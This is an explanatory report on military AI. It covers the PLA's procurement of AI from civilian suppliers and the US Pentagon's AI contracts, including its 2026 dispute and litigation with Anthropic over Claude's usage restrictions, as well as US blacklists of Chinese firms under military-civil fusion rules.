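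*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this idea to two Chinese concepts of war. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts, instead of destroying its forces one by one. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find the enemy's weak points. To attack a fleet, for example, the PLA might gather satellite images, radio signals and sonar recordings. Software would combine them to identify and track each ship, and commanders would choose which one to hit. The whole process has to be faster than the enemy's response.

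Many steps in that process resemble civilian work. Mapping companies find objects in satellite images, and developers of self-driving cars combine data from several sensors. State-owned arms makers have struggled with this kind of technology, which gives the PLA a strong reason to turn to civilian companies. But civilian companies cannot supply everything. The PLA lacks much of the data that military AI needs, such as secret images of foreign weapons and recordings of their radar signals, and it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Image-recognition software that works well on street scenes may do badly at spotting camouflaged missile launchers.

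China's leaders also hope that AI can make up for officers' inexperience. Probasco and two colleagues think this makes decision-support systems, which analyse a situation and suggest what to do, especially attractive to the PLA. They and other researchers also see a danger that officers who rely on these systems because they lack experience may not notice when the advice makes no sense, as an experienced officer might. According to The Decoder, the three also warned in Foreign Affairs that an enemy could deceive such systems by flooding social media with false signals, which might cause unintended escalation.

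The danger of over-reliance is so far inferred from what the PLA wants to buy and what its leaders say about their officers. There is no public evidence that Chinese commanders defer to AI in practice. Probasco and colleagues still recommend that the United States discuss these systems with China. They doubt that the two governments would reach a binding agreement, but think talks could lead to shared norms and minimum technical standards.

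### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced the most detailed public study of the PLA's AI suppliers. They collected 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024 announcing the winners of AI-related contracts. The buyer was usually the PLA, but sometimes a state-owned arms maker. 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, and 1,560 won at least one.

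The researchers found the notices by searching procurement documents for Chinese keywords related to AI. They then classified each notice twice, once with a longer list of keywords and once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and a person decided where the results differed. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include drones, virtual-reality platforms, data collection and hardware that might run AI. The drone maker JOUAV, for example, won 12 of the contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. The study is therefore more about digital and autonomous technology in general than about the kind of AI model behind chatbots.

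The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so the total is roughly a tenth of one percent of military spending over the two years.

McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries together with their parent organisations. They called a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it did not describe itself as state-owned. The table shows the results. The figures for the number of state-owned enterprises and their contracts are calculated from other figures in the study and may be approximate. The monetary figures cover only contracts with a published value.

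| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners and won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises received more than twice as much money. Eleven of the top 15 suppliers by number of contracts were state firms or research institutions with close ties to the arms industry. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars, drones and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state firm. Research institutes that belong to state firms alone won $132.9 million, more than all 243 nontraditional vendors combined.

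The table may understate the new companies' share because it leaves out more than 1,200 suppliers that won only one contract each, worth about $148 million in total. McFaul and colleagues did not classify these suppliers, but if most were also nontraditional vendors, the new companies' total would come close to that of the state firms.

Most nontraditional vendors are young and small. Two-thirds started after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion most actively. At least 208 vendors have less than $10 million in registered capital, the money that shareholders have committed to invest. PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed in Shanghai, is one of the larger ones. It won a $572,622 contract for a data-analysis and AI system and a $222,111 contract for a simulator to train drone operators.

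Some "nontraditional" vendors have ties to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build the government's surveillance of Xinjiang and Tibet, and iFlytek executives were among its new owners. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker also classed as nontraditional, took large investments from two provincial-level governments. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many vendors in the group almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. Their figures are better evidence that the PLA is finding new suppliers than that it is buying from private business.

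All of the Seven Sons won contracts, 114 in total, and Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33 of them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, and its institutes won 92. Civilian universities also won contracts, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 15 and Tsinghua University with seven. Tsinghua agreed to make software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian database of Chinese universities' military ties had rated it "low risk". A foreign university that relied on such a rating could have worked with a PLA supplier without knowing.

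Some of this work concerns reliability. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to study uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by trial and error, and to build an environment for checking the results. McFaul and colleagues think the purpose was probably to test how robust certain systems are. The contract suggests that some military buyers regard unreliable AI as a problem, but a single contract cannot establish how carefully the PLA tests its AI.

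The number of notices rose by 20 percent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16 percent. Their total value rose by 12.5 percent. Some notices from January to April 2023 are missing, so no full-year comparison is possible. The PLA may have bought more AI or advertised more of its purchases. Comparison with earlier years is even harder. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report, examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. The later study covers a different period and a wider range of goods and services, so the roughly eightfold difference between the totals does not measure growth in purchases.

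The data's biggest weakness is that it contains only public notices, so it omits the PLA's secret contracts. Those probably go mainly to state firms, which already have the licences and the trust of military buyers. The PLA also uses public tenders partly to attract companies that have not worked with it before. The notices therefore probably exaggerate the role of newcomers in military AI as a whole.

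Bidding records are similarly limited because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, leaving out companies that lost badly. Each type of supplier won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts for which it appeared as a bidder. These similar rates could mean that new companies compete on equal terms with state firms, but the missing bidders make this uncertain.

### What the PLA asks for

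Requests for proposals give a better idea of what the PLA wants than winning bids, which show who the suppliers are. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, so the PLA was probably paying for prototypes and expected some to fail.

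Many requests concern the sea, where American submarines would seriously threaten the PLA in a war over Taiwan. Military buyers asked for AI that identifies submarines from sonar recordings, makes three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and helps torpedoes find their targets. They also wanted predictions of water temperature, which affects how sound travels. Fishing fleets and weather services use similar predictions, so it is often impossible to tell from a request whether its purpose is military.

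The PLA also requested algorithms that work out a satellite's exact orbit or detect when it changes, which could help either to attack satellites or to protect them. Probasco and colleagues caution that the Chinese term for "target" in these documents can mean any object that a sensor has detected, and that some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital calculations that use no AI.

The PLA sought a system for its commanders that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also asked for software that collects news, social media posts and business data to predict political tension and social unrest. If Chinese leaders came to depend on such software during a crisis, American diplomats would have to consider how their public statements might affect its predictions, as well as how people would interpret them.

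The PLA also wants to influence what people believe. One request was for a system to make deepfakes (realistic but false images, video and sound) that would store material in at least ten languages and replace faces in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Other requests were for deepfake detection, including one for four models and three sets of test data. Some surveillance tools were apparently for use on the PLA's own soldiers. One would check thousands of people's online activity for signs of gambling and other behaviour that might expose them to blackmail.

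Chinese military buyers often name commercial products in their procurement requests. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs, AI models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and American chips. In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek model to translate documents, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

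In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a simulated network on which soldiers can practise. The system had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick name no winner and describe no finished product, so it is unclear whether the unit received a working system. For the larger collection, Probasco and colleagues also could not tell which requests had led to usable technology. Outsiders cannot easily investigate further because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual requests, which they considered sensitive.

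Secrecy would have kept out the commercial companies that the PLA hoped to attract, and Probasco and colleagues think this is partly why its published requests were so detailed. Publishing them also has some value for other countries, which can learn what the PLA is trying to build and need not assume the worst. If China returns to private tenders, foreign governments will have to rely more on secret intelligence and guesswork, which would deepen the security dilemma.

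### How well fusion works

American officials have often treated fusion as a working system for moving technology from civilian laboratories to the PLA. Pompeo argued that even technology meant for peaceful use created "enormous" risks, because China was removing the barriers between its civilian and military sectors. Some American officers hold a similar view. In *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Farrow argues that China invests in advanced technology to strengthen its economy, then uses fusion to turn it into military equipment quickly and efficiently. He recommends that the United States disrupt this process. Lee (2025) writes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that the policy has already accelerated the PLA's modernization.

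CNAS called military-civil fusion "primarily aspirational" in 2021. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles. That was up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Most companies could earn more from civilian customers, and those that wanted military work faced slow procurement, licences and secrecy rules. State-owned arms makers defended their monopolies. Military leaders sometimes bought from them even when private companies had better products, because of graft or familiarity with the state firms.

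Corruption has remained a problem. In June 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, for bribery. From 2017 to 2022 he had run the military's main department for buying equipment, while Xi's new commission was supposed to be opening procurement to outsiders. The Asia Society reported in February 2026 that senior defence-industry officials had been expelled from China's legislature, which usually follows accusations of corruption or disobedience. The effect of these purges on new companies is hard to predict. They may remove officials who protected the state firms, but may also make the remaining officials afraid to buy from an unknown supplier.

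CSET's award data weakens the claim that the PLA is still closed to outsiders, at least for software, data analysis and small drones, but it does not refute CNAS's wider argument. Even if all 1,560 winners had been private high-tech companies, they would have made up less than 0.5 percent of the more than 400,000 certified high-tech companies China had by 2024. State firms also remain largely protected from competition for major weapons. Fusion can therefore be working fairly well for cheap digital products and badly for ships, missiles and fighter aircraft.

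One exception is the TB-001, a combat drone from Sichuan Tengden. A former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and it later sold the drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases in which a company that was not state-owned supplied the PLA with a complete military system. The case supports the pipeline view, since a new company produced a weapon that the PLA uses. But the founder already knew how to design military aircraft, so the case is weaker evidence that an ordinary technology company could do the same.

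Even where new suppliers are succeeding, MCF may not be the cause, and McFaul and colleagues say its role in the trends in their data is unclear. Many of the vendors started while Xi was promoting fusion, but Chinese technology companies in general were also growing rapidly then. The PLA would probably have bought more commercial AI anyway because the technology had improved so much. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare companies that received subsidies or easier licences with similar companies that did not, but public records do not allow this comparison.

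It is possible to doubt that the policy has succeeded and still worry about its effects. In a companion article for CNAS (2021), Kania and Laskai called American worries legitimate because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), her testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Kania called fusion a "consequential component" of China's strategy to overtake the United States. She expected it to matter most in newer fields such as AI, robotics and space, where the American lead is less secure.

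The PLA may hardly need a fusion policy to get the most capable AI models. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so a military unit can use one without a contract or any help from the company. Only five of the 338 repeat winners have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Unitree are based. This suggests that the PLA gets much of its best civilian technology indirectly, by paying lesser-known contractors to adapt products that anyone can obtain. Neither ending MCF nor a promise from DeepSeek to refuse military work would prevent this.

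## How the US military obtains and uses commercial AI

The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without the company's help, but the most capable American models are closed, so the US military has to get them from their developers, who can attach conditions. Google suffered no known punishment for leaving a military project in 2018, but when Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions in 2026, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws.

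### Project Maven and the Defense Innovation Unit

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply commercial AI to drone video. Drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch, and the software was meant to pick out people, vehicles and buildings. Google supplied some of the AI. In spring 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

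After Google withdrew from Maven, other companies took over the work, with Palantir, a data-analysis company, as the main contractor. Maven grew into a system that combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose targets. By May 2025, Palantir's contract was worth up to almost $1.3 billion. Google's withdrawal probably changed who built Maven more than what Maven does. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in a blog post that cited global competition for AI leadership.

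Unlike Maven, which was a single project, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was meant to change how the Pentagon buys technology. Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened it in Silicon Valley in 2015 because start-ups avoided a procurement process that could take years. DIU publishes a short description of a military problem, and companies answer with a brief pitch. It invites the best ones to present, then negotiates an agreement for a prototype, which it usually aims to sign within two or three months. These agreements, called "other transactions", are exempt from most procurement rules. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can order it in quantity without holding another competition.

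The PLA's small contracts with short deadlines serve much the same purpose as the US military's "other transaction" agreements. These agreements also leave more room for bargaining than ordinary procurement contracts, so a company can often keep its intellectual property. But they receive weaker oversight, since many of the rules that slow ordinary procurement exist to ensure fair competition and public disclosure.

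### Agreements with AI developers

The Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Their combined ceiling of $800 million exceeds the $535.5 million in public PLA contracts that CSET counted for 2023 and 2024, though the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

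On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services and to make new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. The strategy described military AI as a race and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect "alignment" (making AI behave as its developers intend). This is unusually direct evidence that competition can lower the priority of safety, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers still test each Claude model before approving it for military use.

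Hegseth also wants to change how the armed forces are organised. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands run operations of a particular kind or in a particular region. This one would also have powers over staff, money and purchasing that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

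The command has a target date of 1 October 2027 but still needs Congress's approval, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Until then, an office led by DIU's director, Owen West, will run Project Agincourt, which pairs soldiers with entrepreneurs to develop and adapt equipment quickly. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* also describes Project Meridian, a study of future warfare and of the capabilities the military lacks. Musk, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, lead the study. Musk and Luckey both have companies that could profit from supplying the capabilities they identify as missing.

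### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began negotiating with Anthropic over adding Claude to the department's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

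Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. Government agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. He objected to autonomous weapons because, he said, Claude was not yet reliable enough, which left room for Anthropic to change its position if the technology improved.

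The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement. But current law does not clearly rule out either. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. So the two sides were mainly arguing over who should set the limits.

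The Pentagon had a serious argument that officers under attack could not wait for a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), by a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product. Anthropic replied that its restrictions concerned broad areas of use "and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

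Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

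On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to make the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which both host Claude and have invested in Anthropic.

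The Pentagon made the designation official on 3 March. The government had publicly used such powers only once before, according to Lawfare. On 4 March, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cyber skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The government's need for Claude gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but not enough to get the designation withdrawn.

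### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters, and some of its security-cleared staff would stay involved. After criticism from the public and its employees, OpenAI added a sentence to the contract prohibiting the intentional surveillance of Americans.

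In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". His criticism has some merit, because OpenAI's original contract relied largely on existing laws and Pentagon policies, which Anthropic considered inadequate. But OpenAI's filters could give it a technical check that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would have depended on the department to keep its word.

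xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before the deadline. Google's Gemini had been available on GenAI.mil since December 2025. Some staff at these companies disagreed with their employers' readiness to replace Anthropic. The court docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in support of Anthropic.

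### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 9 March 2026, it filed one case in a federal trial court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 provision on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
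| Who can be the source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free-speech claim | Accepted | Rejected |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that her early ruling rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the law allowed the government to brand an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it. By August the evidence looked worse for the government, because its whole justification was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation.

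The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company had shown that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin found no evidence of such a plan and noted that the Pentagon tests each new version. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic in work unrelated to the military.

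The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the US war with Iran. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime. In its main ruling, the court relied on a broader definition of supply-chain risk. Under the 2018 law, a person can create such a risk by "manipulating" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks.

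The two judges in the majority said that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

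The majority's reading could affect AI safety well beyond this case. Every leading American developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. If such training counts as manipulation, it could help justify a designation. The court also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so the risk probably falls mainly on companies that keep restrictions the Pentagon dislikes.

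Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

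For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors, and civilian agencies may use Claude.

### Legal powers in the United States and China

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of other work. It is unclear whether this power extends to making a company remove safety limits from an AI model. The government could argue that Claude without restrictions is the same product on different terms, while a company could answer that retraining a model to stop refusing requests means making a new product. No court had to decide, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act.

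China's laws are broader and vaguer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and direct companies' production after ordering a mobilisation. Neither law creates a general peacetime duty to give inventions to the PLA. By law, both governments can commandeer industry in an emergency, and the larger differences are in what happens when a company refuses.

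American companies can refuse, though the consequences have become more severe since Google left Maven. Anthropic refused publicly, sued the government and kept its restrictions, although it told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Chinese companies sometimes resist too, but quietly, as Didi did when it handed regulators its data on paper. The drone maker DJI says it opposes the use of its products in combat, but PLA units have still asked for its drones. No leading Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused an order from the military.

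Courts can protect an American company, but that protection is uncertain. The government obeyed Judge Lin's order for five months before her final ruling, while the D.C. Circuit largely deferred to the Pentagon. Chinese companies can sue government agencies over many ordinary decisions, but the law bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Chinese judges also work under the Communist Party's leadership, so a company could not expect them to overrule the party on national security.

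Anthropic's lawsuits made public the negotiators' emails, the Pentagon's reasoning and a detailed account of Hegseth's ultimatum. Outsiders know of no similar disclosures about a Chinese company. The contrast is smaller in ordinary purchasing, where the PLA's published requests for 2023 and 2024 were often more specific about the AI it wanted than the Pentagon's announcements of its $200 million agreements. Both countries keep their most sensitive uses of AI secret.

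### Whether the two systems are converging

The case for convergence is that each government has adopted some of the other's methods. China has opened some military contracts to competition and set up an office in Shenzhen that resembles DIU. The US government has become more willing to direct companies and to own parts of them. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives reserve officers, including one each from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir. In August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Hegseth's attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing his terms also looks like the pressure that American officials criticise in China.

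Others see the dispute as evidence of how different the United States and China remain. Anthropic criticised the president's policy, sued his administration and won one of its two cases. The government pointed out in court that the company still spoke freely and had risen in value. An American company can decline military work altogether, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to compel Anthropic.

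The United States and China have converged more in how they buy technology than in how far the law restrains the state. But US legal restraints are weaker than they looked in 2018. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a company from its supply chain for building in limits that the company disclosed, and the court may be slow to intervene during a war.

### A company's power to keep a safety limit

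Anthropic had kept both restrictions as of November 2026, so a company can keep a safety limit despite strong government pressure. Its fast growth and many private customers helped. A start-up that earned most of its money from the Pentagon would probably have given in.

But the restrictions applied only to Claude. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, xAI and Google, just as it had found other companies for Maven. Neither court said the Pentagon had to accept a supplier's limits, and Lin stressed that it was free to choose another vendor. Anthropic's refusal may still have had some effect beyond Claude, because it drew attention to domestic surveillance, and OpenAI tightened its contract under the resulting criticism.

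The government rarely invoked China in the dispute. Trump and Hegseth wrote about American troops and the authority of elected leaders, and the D.C. Circuit wrote about a war with Iran. Michael, however, told CBS News in February that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing. Competition with China had more influence earlier, through the January strategy, which made speed the priority and "any lawful use" a standard demand. The competition also strengthens the Pentagon's case against limits set by any single company, because officials can say that the PLA faces no such obstacle.

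Competition among American developers did at least as much to weaken Anthropic's position. If all of them had insisted on the same restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have had to accept those terms, use less capable open-weight models or try to compel a company. Congress could achieve more by writing the two restrictions into law, since "any lawful use" would then exclude both uses whichever company supplied the model.

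## US blacklists and visa bans based on military-civil fusion

The Pentagon had to stretch general purchasing laws to exclude Anthropic, but it has a dedicated list for Chinese companies. Since 2021, a company can be listed for meeting the legal definition of a "military-civil fusion contributor", a term taken from a Chinese policy slogan. The definition depends mostly on where a company is located, which ministries it deals with and what state help it receives, and less on what it has done for the PLA. The list therefore includes firms with no known weapons work, several of which have sued.

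### How fusion became a legal test

In 1998 Congress told the Pentagon, in a provision known as Section 1237, to name "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon published no list until June 2020, according to *Chinese Military-Civil Fusion and Section 1260H* (Brunner and Weinstein, 2021). In November 2020 Trump barred Americans from investing in the companies on the list.

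Congress then created a parallel list in Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021. A company belongs on this list if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States, does some commercial business and has one of two kinds of link to China's military. It can belong to the PLA or act on its behalf, or it can be a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The original text, reproduced in U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), counted as contributors any entities that:

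- knowingly receive help from the Chinese government or Communist Party through science and technology efforts begun under China's military-industrial planning apparatus
- have an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, including research partnerships
- receive help, direction or policy guidance from the state defence-industry agency
- count as a "defense enterprise" under the State Council's definition
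- reside in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, have an affiliation with one or receive state help through one
- hold a Chinese licence for military production
- advertise on Chinese platforms for buying military equipment
- seem "appropriate" to the secretary of defense for any other reason

A company that meets any one of these criteria is a contributor. A missile maker would meet several, but a toy company would also count if it had a factory in an industrial park covered by the criteria.

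Brunner and Weinstein thought in 2021 that the new list might be narrower than the old one, because the law covered bodies under China's military command and left out most civilian ministries. In December 2024, Congress widened the law to cover companies "affiliated with" the PLA, the police, the industry ministry or the commission that manages state-owned firms, and defined affiliation as "close formal or informal association". It also added companies the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion", a title for manufacturers that lead the market in a narrow product line. The Pentagon must now publish a justification for each listing, which can be a single sentence.

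### What a listing does

Commerce Department officials use a different blacklist, the Entity List, and the State Department applies a fusion test of its own to visa applicants.

| Measure | Who applies it | Whom it covers | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1260H list | Pentagon | Companies with military or certain state ties, and fusion contributors | No Pentagon contracts, and less access to other federal money |
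| Entity List | Commerce Department | Organisations that threaten US security or foreign policy interests | Exporters need a licence to supply them |
| Proclamation 10043 | State Department | Graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support fusion | No visa |

The 1260H list began as little more than a public warning. Since 30 June 2026, however, the law has barred the Pentagon from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies, and other laws deny those companies some Homeland Security and Energy Department funds. Americans may generally still do business with them, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026).

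American firms need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and officials will probably refuse one, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The rules for the list do not require a finding about military-civil fusion, but the Commerce Department cited fusion when it added SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in December 2020. It also cited the company's dealings with the Chinese arms industry.

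### Xiaomi, Hesai and DJI

The smartphone maker Xiaomi won the first important case, in 2021, under the older Section 1237. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in AI and 5G and on a state award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence weak, because more than 500 entrepreneurs had won the award and AI and 5G were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He also read "affiliated" as requiring common ownership or effective control, which the Pentagon had not shown. He blocked the listing in March, and by late May Xiaomi was off the list, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *US judge's halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec*. The case is now a weaker precedent because Congress has since chosen a much looser definition of affiliation.

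Hesai makes lidar, laser sensors that map a car's surroundings. The Pentagon blacklisted it in January 2024 and, after Hesai sued, relisted it that October with more evidence. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing on evidence that Hesai had built or planned development centres in two industrial zones, one in Chongqing and one in the Jiading district of Shanghai. A planning document for the Chongqing zone mentioned military-civilian innovation, and an article announced a military-civil fusion industry alliance in Jiading.

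Hesai objected that Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would also count as contributors on this reasoning. Friedman replied that residence is enough because the law says "residing in" a zone. He avoided an absurd result by holding that the Pentagon must also show that a company contributes to China's defence industrial base, but he refused to limit such contributors to companies that supply the military.

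The drone maker DJI lost before the same judge in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. Dep't of Def.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Friedman reasoned that DJI's drones had real military uses and that the company's policy against such use was irrelevant. Both companies appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which later upheld Anthropic's designation.

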